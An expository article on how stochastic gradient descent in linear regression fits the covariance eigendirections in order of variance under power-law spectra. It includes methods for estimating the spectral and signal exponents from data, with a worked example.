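# Which directions stochastic gradient descent fits first when the data covariance has a power-law spectrum

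## Linear regression, the data covariance and stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard procedure for training machine-learning models. Starting from initial parameters, it repeatedly takes a few random examples, computes the error on them, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers that error. For most models, nobody can predict where the parameters will be after ten thousand steps. But for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of input values, a few lines of algebra give the expected error after any number of steps. The algebra also shows that SGD first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most.

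The error that remains when training stops therefore depends on how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from one direction to the next. In many real data sets it falls roughly as a power law, with the variance along the $i$-th direction proportional to $i$ raised to a fixed negative power. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a paper on strong models that learn from weaker ones, assumes a power law partly because theories of learning curves, which plot test error against the amount of training, are usually tested on this case.

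### Squared error and the covariance

Each example consists of an input $x$, a list of numbers, and a label $y$, a single number. The model has one weight per input number and predicts $w \cdot x$, the sum of each weight times its input number. Its risk is its average squared error on new examples, $R(w) = \mathbb{E}(y - w \cdot x)^2$, and $w^*$ denotes the weights that minimize it. The label noise $\varepsilon = y - w^* \cdot x$ is the part of $y$ that no linear predictor can predict, and its variance $\sigma^2$ is the lowest risk a linear predictor can reach. Training affects only the excess risk, $R(w) - R(w^*)$.

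The excess risk depends on the inputs only through their covariance $H = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$, whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the average of $x_j x_k$. Strictly, $H$ is a matrix of second moments. Dieuleveut and Bach (2014), in *Non-parametric Stochastic Approximation with Large Step-sizes*, call it the non-centred covariance because the mean is not subtracted. If the inputs have a large mean, $H$ has a large second moment in the direction of that mean, and a software routine that centres the data first removes this contribution.

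For example, a two-dimensional cloud of points centered at the origin might form a long thin ellipse, tilted at 45 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2 along its length and 0.5 across it. Both coordinates have variance 2.125, so their variances alone don't show that the cloud is elongated. The eigenvectors of $H$, the directions $u$ for which $Hu$ is a multiple $\lambda u$ of $u$, do show this. They are the long axis of the ellipse, with eigenvalue $\lambda_1 = 4$, and the short axis, with eigenvalue $\lambda_2 = 0.25$. In general, the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the average squared value of the inputs along direction $i$, and the directions are conventionally numbered from the largest eigenvalue down.

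These directions split the excess risk into separate pieces. Because $w^*$ is the best predictor, the noise $\varepsilon$ has no correlation with any input coordinate; if it had, a small change to $w^*$ would lower the risk further. So when one substitutes $y = w^* \cdot x + \varepsilon$ into the risk and expands the square, the cross term vanishes:

$$R(w) = \sigma^2 + (w - w^*)^\top H\, (w - w^*).$$

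Now measure $w$ along the eigenvectors, with $w_i$ for its component along direction $i$. The matrix $H$ becomes diagonal and

$$R(w) - R(w^*) = \sum_i \lambda_i \,(w_i - w^*_i)^2 .$$

Each direction adds its squared weight error times its variance to the risk. In the elliptical cloud, a weight error of 1 along the long axis adds 4 to the risk, while the same error along the short axis adds 0.25, because the inputs usually don't extend far enough in that direction for the error to change predictions much.

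The formula also holds for infinitely many directions, which is how the theory represents models with very many parameters. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) uses it in exactly this form and requires only that the eigenvalues have a finite sum. Dieuleveut and Bach point out that the excess risk can then go to zero even though $w$ need not converge to $w^*$ in ordinary distance and $w^*$ may not even have finite length. For that reason, they judge a predictor by its excess risk alone.

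### The SGD step

With one example per step, SGD updates the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - w \cdot x)\,x ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The bracket is the current prediction error, and the step always points along the input just drawn. Suppose $w = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$, and the elliptical cloud supplies the point $x = (2, 1)$ with label 3. The error is 3, the new weights are $(0.6, 0.3)$, and the prediction for that point rises from 0 to 1.5. Along the long axis of the cloud this point extends three times as far as along the short one, so the weights also move three times as far that way. Averaged over all examples, the step along direction $i$ is $\eta \lambda_i (w^*_i - w_i)$, and the factor $\lambda_i$ in it is what puts the high-variance directions first.

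In practice, each SGD update usually averages the steps from a batch of $m$ examples. This leaves the expected step unchanged and divides the variance of the random scatter around it by $m$. As $m$ grows without limit, the scatter disappears and SGD becomes gradient descent on the exact risk. In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this dependence on $m$ to work out when a training run should move from small batches to large ones, and they test the answer on language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters.

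The calculations assume one-pass SGD, in which every step draws fresh examples, so $T$ steps with batches of $m$ use $Tm$ samples. The averages above are exact because each fresh example is independent of the current weights. Wu and colleagues contrast one-pass SGD, which stops when the data run out, with batch gradient descent, which reuses the whole data set at every step and can run indefinitely. Dieuleveut and Bach treat the single pass as a kind of early stopping that guards against overfitting without a penalty term.

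Training progress depends mainly on the effective time $\tau = \eta T$, the product of the step size $\eta$ and the number of steps $T$. If the step size changes during training, $\tau$ is the sum of the step sizes.

### Two power laws

Two exponents describe a problem. The spectral exponent $a$ sets how quickly the input variance decays across directions, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-a}$. A larger $a$ concentrates the variance in fewer directions. With infinitely many directions, the first ten hold 94 per cent of the total variance when $a = 2$ and 44 per cent when $a = 1.2$.

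If there are infinitely many directions, the exponent $a$ has to exceed 1, since otherwise the total variance is infinite. Kahalé (2026), in *Stochastic gradient descent with initial regularization*, notes that in any data set with finite total variance, the $i$-th eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is at most that total divided by $i$, because the $i$ largest eigenvalues are all at least as big as $\lambda_i$. Finite variance therefore already guarantees decay at least as fast as $1/i$, and any faster decay is an added assumption. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, study $a$ below 1, but they have to keep the number of directions finite and shrink the step size as that number grows.

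The signal exponent $b$ describes the target. Direction $i$ contributes $\lambda_i (w^*_i)^2$ to the label's variance, and this contribution is assumed to fall as $i^{-b}$ with $b > 1$. When $b$ is large, the label depends almost wholly on the leading directions, which makes the problem easy. When $b$ is near 1, much of the signal lies in directions where the inputs barely vary, so learning is slow. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same $a$ and $b$ and describes a larger $b$ as a simpler task.

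The true weights satisfy $(w^*_i)^2 \propto i^{a-b}$. Their magnitudes are about equal if $b = a$ and shrink with $i$ if $b > a$. If $b < a$ they grow with $i$, though the label's variance stays finite. Wang and colleagues, in different notation, call tasks easy when $b > a$ and hard otherwise, and the best batch-size schedule differs between the two groups.

Neither exponent is meaningful when all directions have equal variance. *Learning Curves for SGD on Structured Features* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) shows that SGD then learns every linear target at the same rate, and the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. With power-law inputs, some targets are much easier to learn than others, and adding more and more directions with tiny variance hardly changes the learning curve.

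### Why the same theory covers some neural networks

The input $x$ need not be the raw data. For example, we can pass an image through a fixed function $\psi$, which may be nonlinear, and predict with $w \cdot \psi(\text{image})$. This prediction is still linear in the weights, and SGD changes only the weights, so every formula above holds with $\psi(\text{image})$ in place of $x$ and with $H$ as the covariance of the features. The noise $\varepsilon$ then includes any part of the label that the features cannot express linearly. Kernel regression is also linear regression on fixed features, of which there may be infinitely many.

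Bordelon and Pehlevan apply this to two kinds of network. In a random feature model, $\psi$ multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The random matrix never changes, and training adjusts only the last layer. The other case is a very wide network, one with a great many units per layer, close to its starting point. Its parameters move so little during training that the output is nearly a linear function of the movement:

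$$f(x, \theta) \approx f(x, \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The displacement $\theta - \theta_0$ corresponds to $w$, so training starts at $w = 0$. The gradient at initialisation corresponds to the features.

The substitution has two drawbacks, one of which concerns the noise. The average step depends on $H$ alone, but the scatter around it depends on fourth moments, which are averages of products of four feature values. For Gaussian inputs $H$ determines these too, so the exact formulas usually assume Gaussian inputs. Bordelon and Pehlevan also solved the general case, which requires tracking $N^2$ quantities for $N$ features. For one random feature model, they found that the true fourth moments differed from the Gaussian ones by only about 5 per cent.

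The other, more serious drawback is that the theory requires fixed features. A network of ordinary width changes its features as it trains, which changes $H$, and Bordelon and Pehlevan list this as the main limitation of their results.

### The prediction problem and a running example

Given $a$ and $b$ for a data set, a step size $\eta$ and a number of steps $T$, we want to predict which weights $w_i$ will come close to $w^*_i$ and how much excess risk will remain. The bias is the part of this risk that would remain even if SGD took $T$ steps of size $\eta$ with exact gradients, because $T$ is too small. The rest, the variance, comes from the randomness of the examples and their labels.

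One example will serve throughout. Take infinitely many directions with $\lambda_i = i^{-2}$ and every true weight $w^*_i = 1$, so that $a = b = 2$. Start from $w = 0$ and run one-pass SGD with one example per step, a constant $\eta = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, which gives $\tau = 1{,}000$. At the start every weight is wrong by exactly 1, and the excess risk is

$$\sum_{i \ge 1} i^{-2} = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.645 .$$

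Direction 1 accounts for 61 per cent of the 1.645, and all the directions beyond the hundredth together account for 0.6 per cent. SGD has infinitely many weights to learn from 10,000 samples, and $w^*$ has infinite length, so SGD cannot come close to $w^*$ in Euclidean distance, but it can still remove most of the 1.645.

The step size is cautious. The bounds that Wu and colleagues use for SGD hold for step sizes up to one quarter of the reciprocal of the total variance, a limit of 0.152 here. The example is simpler than their set-up and that of Lin and colleagues because it keeps the step size constant, while both groups halve it at regular intervals during the run. On the schedule of Lin and colleagues, 10,000 steps with an initial step size of 0.1 would give an effective time of only about 150.

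### The same exponents under other names

Papers in this literature use the same letters for different quantities, so a reader looking up a formula has to check the notation first. Bordelon and Pehlevan use $a$ and $b$ the other way round. Paquette and colleagues write the inputs' standard deviations as $j^{-\alpha}$ and the true weights as $j^{-\beta}$, so the eigenvalues are $j^{-2\alpha}$ and the signal is $j^{-2\alpha - 2\beta}$.

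Papers with roots in statistics use capacity and source conditions. The capacity condition is a bound on the eigenvalues, $\lambda_i \lesssim i^{-a}$. Its name is misleading, because a larger capacity exponent means that fewer directions matter. The source condition, as Wu and colleagues write it, requires $\sum_i \lambda_i^{1-2r} (w^*_i)^2$ to be finite for some $r \ge 0$. Under the two power laws the terms of this sum are $i^{2ar - b}$, so it converges when $b > 1 + 2ar$, and the conversion $b = 1 + 2ar$ is the boundary case. Kahalé's $r$ is smaller than theirs by one half. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026), which compares SGD with a method that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, writes $q$ for the spectrum and $s$ for the source.

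| Work | $a$ equals | $b$ equals | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | $a$ | $b$ | $a = 2,\ b = 2$ |
| Bordelon and Pehlevan | their $b$ | their $a$ | $b = 2,\ a = 2$ |
| Paquette and colleagues | $2\alpha$ | $2\alpha + 2\beta$ | $\alpha = 1,\ \beta = 0$ |
| Wu and colleagues | $a$ | $1 + 2ar$ | $a = 2,\ r = 1/4$ |
| Wang and colleagues | $\beta$ | $1 + s\beta$ | $\beta = 2,\ s = 1/2$ |
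| Kahalé | $\alpha$ | $1 + \alpha + 2\alpha r$ | $\alpha = 2,\ r = -1/4$ |

Constants also differ between papers. Kahalé and Wang et al. put a factor of one half in front of the squared error, so the starting excess risk of the running example would be 0.822 in their units. Paquette et al. sum the steps of a batch, while most others average them, so their step size times the batch size corresponds to $\eta$ here.

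## Estimating the two exponents from data

We assumed $a = b = 2$ in the running example, but for a real data set we have to estimate both exponents from a finite number of noisy examples. We choose the features in which the model is linear, estimate their covariance, fit a straight line to its eigenvalues on a log-log plot, and measure how much of the label's variance lies along each direction. A mistake at any of these steps can still produce plausible estimates.

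### Choosing the features

The relevant covariance is that of the vector the trained weights multiply. This vector contains the pixels for a linear model on images, the last layer's inputs for a random feature model, and the initial gradients for a very wide network. These gradients can have millions of entries, which makes their covariance matrix too large to compute. The Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between $n$ examples, is only $n \times n$, and its nonzero eigenvalues divided by $n$ are the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance. For many kernels, one can compute only the Gram matrix.

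The exponents depend on the choice of features. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) estimates them for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). It uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends only on the distance between two images, and a polynomial kernel, which depends on their inner product. The last column gives $b = 1 + 2ar$, where $r$ is the paper's source exponent.

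| Data set | Kernel | $a$ | $r$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RBF | 1.16 | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | polynomial | 1.51 | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| MNIST | RBF | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| FashionMNIST | polynomial | 1.28 | 0.28 | 1.72 |

Changing the kernel on the same photographs raises $a$ from 1.16 to 1.51 but hardly changes $b$. Estimates of $b$ can still differ widely between studies. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) reports 1.36 for MNIST, far from 2.5, and 1.07 for CIFAR-10. In that study, however, $b - 1$ was very close to the rate at which the test error of kernel regression fell as the training set grew. An estimate of $b$ can therefore predict how fast test error falls, provided it is computed from the features and labels of the model in question.

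### Estimating the covariance

The sample covariance is the average of $x x^\top$ over the $n$ examples. Subtracting the mean first changes little in the tail, because it only subtracts a rank-one matrix from this average. With eigenvalues in decreasing order, each centred eigenvalue therefore lies between the uncentred one of the same index and the one after it.

A small sample distorts the spectrum more. It gives at most $n$ nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the true number of directions. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) gives the example of three data points, which always lie in a plane and so give only two nonzero eigenvalues after centring. The nonzero eigenvalues are also distorted. Bonner Lab's tutorial *Dealing with noisy data* points out that even pure random numbers have a structured sample spectrum, which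 follows the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. With four samples per dimension and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the sample eigenvalues spread from 0.25 to 2.25.

Sampling also distorts the eigenvalues of power-law data. In a finite sample the directions overlap by chance. Overlap with lower-variance directions pushes each sample eigenvalue up, and overlap with higher-variance directions pushes it down. When the spectrum decays slowly, the upward push is stronger. For Gaussian inputs with infinitely many directions, $a = 1.2$ and $n = 10{,}000$, random-matrix theory puts the 100th sample eigenvalue about 5 per cent above the true one and the 1,000th about 44 per cent above. A line through the 10th and 100th eigenvalues then gives an exponent of 1.18, and a line through the 100th and 1,000th gives 1.06. With $a = 2$ the two pushes nearly cancel, and the 1,000th eigenvalue is accurate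 to within 1 per cent.

Recomputing the spectrum from half of the data and from a quarter shows which range is reliable. The curves coincide at small indices and separate at larger ones, and a fit should stop where they separate. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* similarly plots its curves for increasing sample sizes.

### Fitting the slope

If $\lambda_i = C i^{-a}$, a plot of $\log \lambda_i$ against $\log i$ is a straight line with slope $-a$. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) fitted this line to the eigenvalues of the pixel covariance of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Over indices 11 to 200, they found $a = 1.35$, and the line explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in $\log \lambda_i$. Over indices 1 to 100, with the 10,000 test images included, they found $a = 1.29$. They warn that the slope depends on the fitting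 range, so only slopes from the same range are comparable.

This difference in $a$ changes the predicted number of fitted directions. After an effective time $\tau$, SGD has largely fitted the directions with $\lambda_i$ above $1/\tau$, and if $\lambda_1 = 1$ there are about $\tau^{1/a}$ of them. At $\tau = 1{,}000$, this gives 212 directions for $a = 1.29$ and 167 for $a = 1.35$. It is therefore best to estimate $a$ over the range of indices that the training run will reach.

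Paquette, Xiao and Zhu start the fit at index 11 because in trained networks the leading eigenvalues reflect the means of the ten image classes, which would otherwise dominate the fit. Ordinary least squares also biases the fit because it gives every index the same weight. More than half of the indices from 11 to 200 lie above 100, so the far end of the range largely determines the slope. Fitting to points spaced evenly in $\log i$ avoids this.

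A single exponent also hides any bend in the spectrum. *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) defines a local exponent, the slope of the log-log curve around each index. If the local exponent stays level over a decade or more of indices, one value of $a$ describes that range. If it settles at two different levels, describing the spectrum takes two slopes and the index where they meet.

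Another way to estimate $a$ is to fit the variance from index $k$ onward, $\sum_{i \ge k} \lambda_i$, which falls as $k^{1-a}$ under a power law. The summation smooths out irregularities in single eigenvalues. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021) estimates $a$ this way, choosing the range by eye, and notes that the curve drops sharply at its end because the sample is finite.

The sum must include every eigenvalue after the $k$th. If $a = 1.2$ and a software routine returns only the first 10,000 eigenvalues, the truncated sum falls as $k^{-0.41}$ instead of $k^{-0.2}$ between $k = 100$ and $k = 1,000$, and the estimate of $a$ is 1.41. The full tail sum can be computed without the missing eigenvalues by subtracting the first $k$ eigenvalues from the total variance, which is the average of $|x|^2$.

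### Measuring the target along each direction

Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th eigenvector, so $u_i \cdot x$ is an example's coordinate along direction $i$. Because the label noise is uncorrelated with the inputs, the average of $y\,(u_i \cdot x)$ is $\lambda_i w^*_i$. Squaring this average and dividing by $\lambda_i$ gives $\lambda_i (w^*_i)^2$, the signal along direction $i$, which should fall as $i^{-b}$.

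In a finite sample, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to each of these squared coefficients. In the running example with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the signal $i^{-2}$ falls to the noise level of $10^{-4}$ at index 100, and the plot is flat beyond that. A line through the expected values at indices 10 and 1,000 has slope $-1$ instead of $-2$. Points in the flat part also scatter widely on a log scale, because each is the square of a random error.

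The directions also become uncertain. The relative gap between neighbouring eigenvalues is about $a/i$, and once this is smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the sample eigenvectors are mixtures of neighbouring true eigenvectors. In the running example the mixing begins around index 200, and from there only sums over many directions are meaningful.

For both reasons it is better to estimate $b$ from the unexplained variance, the signal that lies beyond the first $k$ directions:

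$$\sum_{i > k} \lambda_i (w^*_i)^2 \propto k^{1-b}.$$

*Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* also uses this curve, with slope $-2ra$ in its notation. At a slope of $-0.23$, which corresponds to the CIFAR-10 value of $b$ for the RBF kernel, a tenfold increase in the number of directions reduces the remaining signal by 41 per cent.

The sum smooths the scatter but also adds up the noise floor. In the running example, the signal beyond the tenth direction is 0.095, while the noise in the same sum is almost 1. If we know $\sigma^2$, we can subtract the noise. Otherwise, we can split the labelled examples into two halves, estimate $\lambda_i w^*_i$ from each half, and multiply the two estimates instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the noise averages to zero. In directions where the products are negative about as often as positive, the signal is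 too weak to measure. We can estimate the eigenvectors without labels, so we can use a separate, larger set of inputs for them.

### Natural images and visual cortex

Nakamuta and Teramae trace the power law in natural images to Field (1987) and Ruderman and Bialek (1993). Averaged over many photographs, the power at spatial frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$. If the statistics are the same in every part of the image, the eigenvectors of the pixel covariance are waves. The number of two-dimensional waves with frequency below $f$ grows as $f^2$, so the wave at frequency $f$ has an index $i$ proportional to $f^2$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ falls roughly as $1/i$. The CIFAR-10 spectrum, with an exponent of 1.35, is noticeably steeper.

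Recordings from the brain became a test case for methods of estimating spectra. Stringer and colleagues, in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), recorded large populations of neurons in awake mice viewing natural images. The variance of the $i$-th component of the responses fell as $1/i$, even after they whitened the images to remove the power law from the input, so the neurons had not simply inherited this decay from the images. According to their theory, $1/i$ is the slowest decay at which similar images still evoke similar responses, and the cortex therefore spreads its information as widely as this smoothness constraint allows.

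Pospisil and Pillow reanalysed these data, which consist of seven recordings of about 10,000 neurons each, made while about 2,800 images were each shown twice. Stringer and colleagues had removed the trial-to-trial noise by comparing the two presentations, much like the split of labels above, and had fitted a line over indices 11 to 500. But noise also rotates the estimated directions away from those with the most signal. In simulations with a known exponent, Pospisil and Pillow found that the original method underestimated it.

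Their own method avoids eigenvectors by estimating the sums $\sum_i \lambda_i^p$ for $p = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, which have unbiased estimates even when there are fewer samples than dimensions. For example, with clean data, the average of $(x \cdot x')^2$ over pairs of different examples estimates $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$. They then look for the spectrum whose sums match the estimates. No single power law matched, but a broken one did, with an exponent of about 0.5 over the first ten directions and about 1.2 afterwards. The original method gave an average of 1.01. Under the broken law, 357 directions hold 75 per cent of the variance, compared with 902 under $1/i$. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

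The evidence for a bend is stronger than the evidence for a tail exponent of exactly 1.2. In the fitted spectrum, the directions beyond the tenth contribute about 70 per cent of the first sum, 20 per cent of the second and 6 per cent of the third. The higher sums therefore hardly constrain the tail, and the estimate of its exponent depends largely on assuming that the tail is a single power law.

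Other brain data are less decisive. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 for monkeys, but from only 166 neurons, and calls for larger recordings. *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) extends the power law to human visual cortex over about four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions.

### Transformer activations

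In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), Ferbach and colleagues measured the activation covariance at each layer of several transformers, with 46 million to more than 2.5 billion parameters, before and after training. The exponent rises with depth and falls during training, and it is often below 1 in shallow layers and after training. When it is below 1, the total variance, which limits the step size, grows with the number of directions.

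In the paper's simplified model, the best setting of one momentum parameter is $1/a$. On real language models the best setting was 0.75 to 0.85, which corresponds to $a$ between 1.18 and 1.33, and some layers have exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3. But the exponents vary so much between layers that some layer would probably match any setting in a fairly wide range. Ferbach and colleagues call the explanation of the best setting an open problem.

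### What a random layer does to the exponent

Often we know the spectrum of the inputs and want that of the features. Take a random feature model with $v$ inputs and $d$ units, each of which applies a function $f$ to its random weighted sum. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu proved that if $f$ is a polynomial of degree $p$, the $j$-th eigenvalue of the outputs is, up to constant factors,

$$\left(\frac{\log^{p-1}(j+1)}{j}\right)^{a}.$$

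The outputs have the same exponent $a$, with a logarithmic correction unless the random projection is purely linear. The logarithm arises, for example, when $f(y) = y^2$, because squaring a weighted sum produces products $x_i x_k$, whose variances are about $(ik)^{-a}$. The number of pairs with $ik \le X$ grows as $X \log X$, so the $j$-th largest variance is slightly above $j^{-a}$.

The proof requires Gaussian inputs, Gaussian random weights and $a > 1$. It also requires enough inputs for the products to fill the layer: $v \ge d$ if $f$ is linear, and $v \ge d^{1/p + \epsilon}$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$ if $f$ has a higher degree $p$. The formula then holds with high probability for almost all of the $d$ eigenvalues. The last few follow $j^{-a}$ up to larger logarithmic factors.

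At realistic sizes, the logarithm is hard to distinguish from a change of exponent. For inputs with $a = 1.31$ and polynomials of degree two and three, the slope over indices 11 to 200 was between 1.06 and 1.17. In the cubic case, the curve approaches its limiting form only at indices of a billion or more. A fitted slope of 1.1 after one random layer is therefore compatible with an input exponent of 1.3.

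In experiments that go beyond the theorem, a random layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, or of tanh units flattened the fitted slope by at most 0.26. Replacing CIFAR-10 images by Gaussian data with the same covariance changed the ReLU spectrum by only a few per cent. Step-function units, which output 0 or 1, add a flat floor at the end of the spectrum. This floor does not come from sampling, so more data will not remove it, but it falls in proportion to $1/d$ as the layer width $d$ grows.

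The changes add up over several layers. The fitted exponent was 1.35 for the pixels. Four random ReLU layers of 1,024 units lowered it to 0.95, or to 0.70 with layer normalisation, which rescales each example's activations. In a random ResNet-20, an image network with shortcut connections between layers, it stayed between 1.13 and 1.34. Training also changes these spectra, so an exponent measured at initialisation describes later training only if the features barely change.

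## The order and timing in which directions are fitted

We can calculate how far SGD has moved the weight along each eigenvector of the data covariance, on average, after any number of steps. The calculation needs only that eigenvector's eigenvalue, the step size and the number of steps.

### The average step along one direction

Write $x_i = u_i \cdot x$ for an input's coordinate along the $i$-th eigenvector $u_i$, and $\delta_i = w_i - w^*_i$ for the weight error. Along direction $i$, the SGD update is

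$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(y - w \cdot x)\,x_i .$$

Since $y = w^* \cdot x + \varepsilon$, the prediction error $y - w \cdot x$ equals $\varepsilon - \sum_j \delta_j x_j$. Substituting this and subtracting $w^*_i$ from both sides gives

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i + \eta\,\varepsilon x_i - \eta \sum_j \delta_j\, x_j x_i .$$

Now average over the example. The noise term vanishes because $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with every input coordinate. The average of $x_j x_i$ is zero for $j \ne i$, because the $u_i$ are eigenvectors of $H$, and it is $\lambda_i$ for $j = i$. The example is fresh and so independent of the current weights, which means that only one term of the sum survives:

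$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda_i)\,\mathbb{E}\,\delta_i .$$

Every step multiplies the average error by the same factor. After $T$ steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta_i(T) = (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^T\,\delta_i(0) \approx e^{-\lambda_i \tau}\,\delta_i(0).$$

The approximation replaces $1 - z$ by $e^{-z}$, which is accurate for small $z$. In the running example $\eta\lambda_i$ is at most 0.1, and the two expressions for the remaining fraction never differ by more than 0.02. The derivation holds for any batch size and does not require Gaussian inputs, but it describes only the average path, and single runs scatter around it.

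When training starts at $w = 0$, SGD has on average covered a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda_i \tau}$ of the distance to $w^*_i$. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derive the same fraction for gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on a fixed data set, where the eigenvalues are those of the sample covariance and the weights move towards the sample's least-squares solution. They trace this kind of early stopping to Strand's 1974 work on inverse problems.

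The same formula holds when the step size varies. Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, use it to analyse a variant of SGD whose steps all have the same length. Its effective step size grows as the gradient shrinks, so $\tau$ advances faster and faster. In the limit of small steps, the error along direction $i$ still decays as $e^{-\lambda_i \tau}$, so this variant fits the directions in the same order but sooner.

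### Why variance sets the speed

SGD fits low-variance directions slowly because $x_i$ affects each step in two ways. If $x_i$ is usually small, an error in $w_i$ hardly changes the prediction, so it contributes little to the prediction error that drives the step. The step points along the input just drawn, so it multiplies that contribution by $x_i$ again. The two factors multiply to $x_i^2$, whose average is $\lambda_i$.

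The elliptical cloud from the introduction has eigenvalues 4 and 0.25. After ten steps with $\eta = 0.1$, the average weight error is 0.6 per cent of its starting value along the long axis and 78 per cent along the short axis. If the inputs had no variance along the short axis, the weight along it would never move (Valeyre, 2026, *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*).

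A larger step size $\eta$ speeds up all directions in the same proportion, but the sum of the variances limits how large it can be. For Gaussian inputs and one example per step, Valeyre proves that the error diverges if $\eta$ reaches $2/\sum_i \lambda_i$. The exact limit is also always below $1/\lambda_1$. In every stable run of this kind, the factors $1 - \eta\lambda_i$ therefore lie between 0 and 1 and increase with $i$, so SGD fits the directions strictly in order of decreasing variance.

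Gradient descent with exact gradients is stable up to $\eta = 2/\lambda_1$, and near this limit the order in which it fits directions can change. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* shows that such large steps can reduce the component with the smallest eigenvalue first. In the running example, exact gradient descent with $\eta = 1.9$ would overshoot along direction 1 at every step, multiplying its error by $-0.9$. The error along direction 2 would shrink fastest, to 0.525 times its previous value at each step, and the errors along directions 3 and 4 would also shrink faster than the error along direction 1. Directions in the far tail would still be fitted last, because their eigenvalues are close to zero.

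### Time constants and the cutoff

The time constant of direction $i$ is $1/(\eta\lambda_i)$, the number of steps in which its average weight error shrinks by a factor of about $e = 2.72$. The squared error shrinks by the same factor in half as many steps, which is why Bordelon and Pehlevan quote a time constant half as long. Under a power law with $\lambda_1 = 1$, the time constant is $i^a/\eta$ steps. In the running example, this is 10 steps for direction 1 and 100,000 for direction 100.

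For the average path in the running example, the table gives the share of the initial squared weight error that remains after 100 to 100,000 steps.

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | below $10^{-90}$ | below $10^{-900}$ | below $10^{-9000}$ |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 82% | 14% | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | below $10^{-80}$ |
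| 31 | 0.00104 | 9,610 | 98% | 81% | 12% | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| Cutoff $k^*$ | | | 3 | 10 | 31 | 100 |

The cutoff $k^*$ is the last direction whose eigenvalue is at least $1/\tau$, which means its time constant is no longer than the run. After 10,000 steps, $1/\tau$ is 0.001, so $k^* = 31$, because direction 31 has eigenvalue 0.00104 and direction 32 has 0.00098. The directions up to $k^*$ form the head, and those beyond it form the tail.

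Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, define the cutoff this way and prove upper and lower bounds on the excess risk that both split the directions there. The bounds agree up to constant factors for Gaussian inputs with independent label noise. They apply to the average of all the SGD weight vectors from the run. This average includes the poor early weights, so its error in the head shrinks much more slowly than that of the final weights. After 10,000 steps, the average keeps about a tenth of the initial weight error along direction 10, or 1 per cent of the squared error, while the final weights keep $2 \times 10^{-9}$ of the squared error. The cutoff is the same in both cases.

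Under a power law, $k^*$ is about $\tau^{1/a}$, so taking ten times as many steps multiplies it by $10^{1/a}$. This factor is 3.2 for $a = 2$, 5.5 for the CIFAR-10 pixel exponent of 1.35, and 6.8 for $a = 1.2$. Doubling the number of fitted directions takes $2^a$ times as many steps, or four times as many in the running example.

The boundary at $k^*$ is gradual. After 10,000 steps of the running example, about 10 per cent of the squared error remains along direction 30 and 90 per cent along direction 138. The transition between these levels spans a 4.7-fold range of indices. With $a = 1.2$, the range is 13-fold because neighbouring eigenvalues are closer together. A slowly decaying spectrum therefore has many partly fitted directions at any time.

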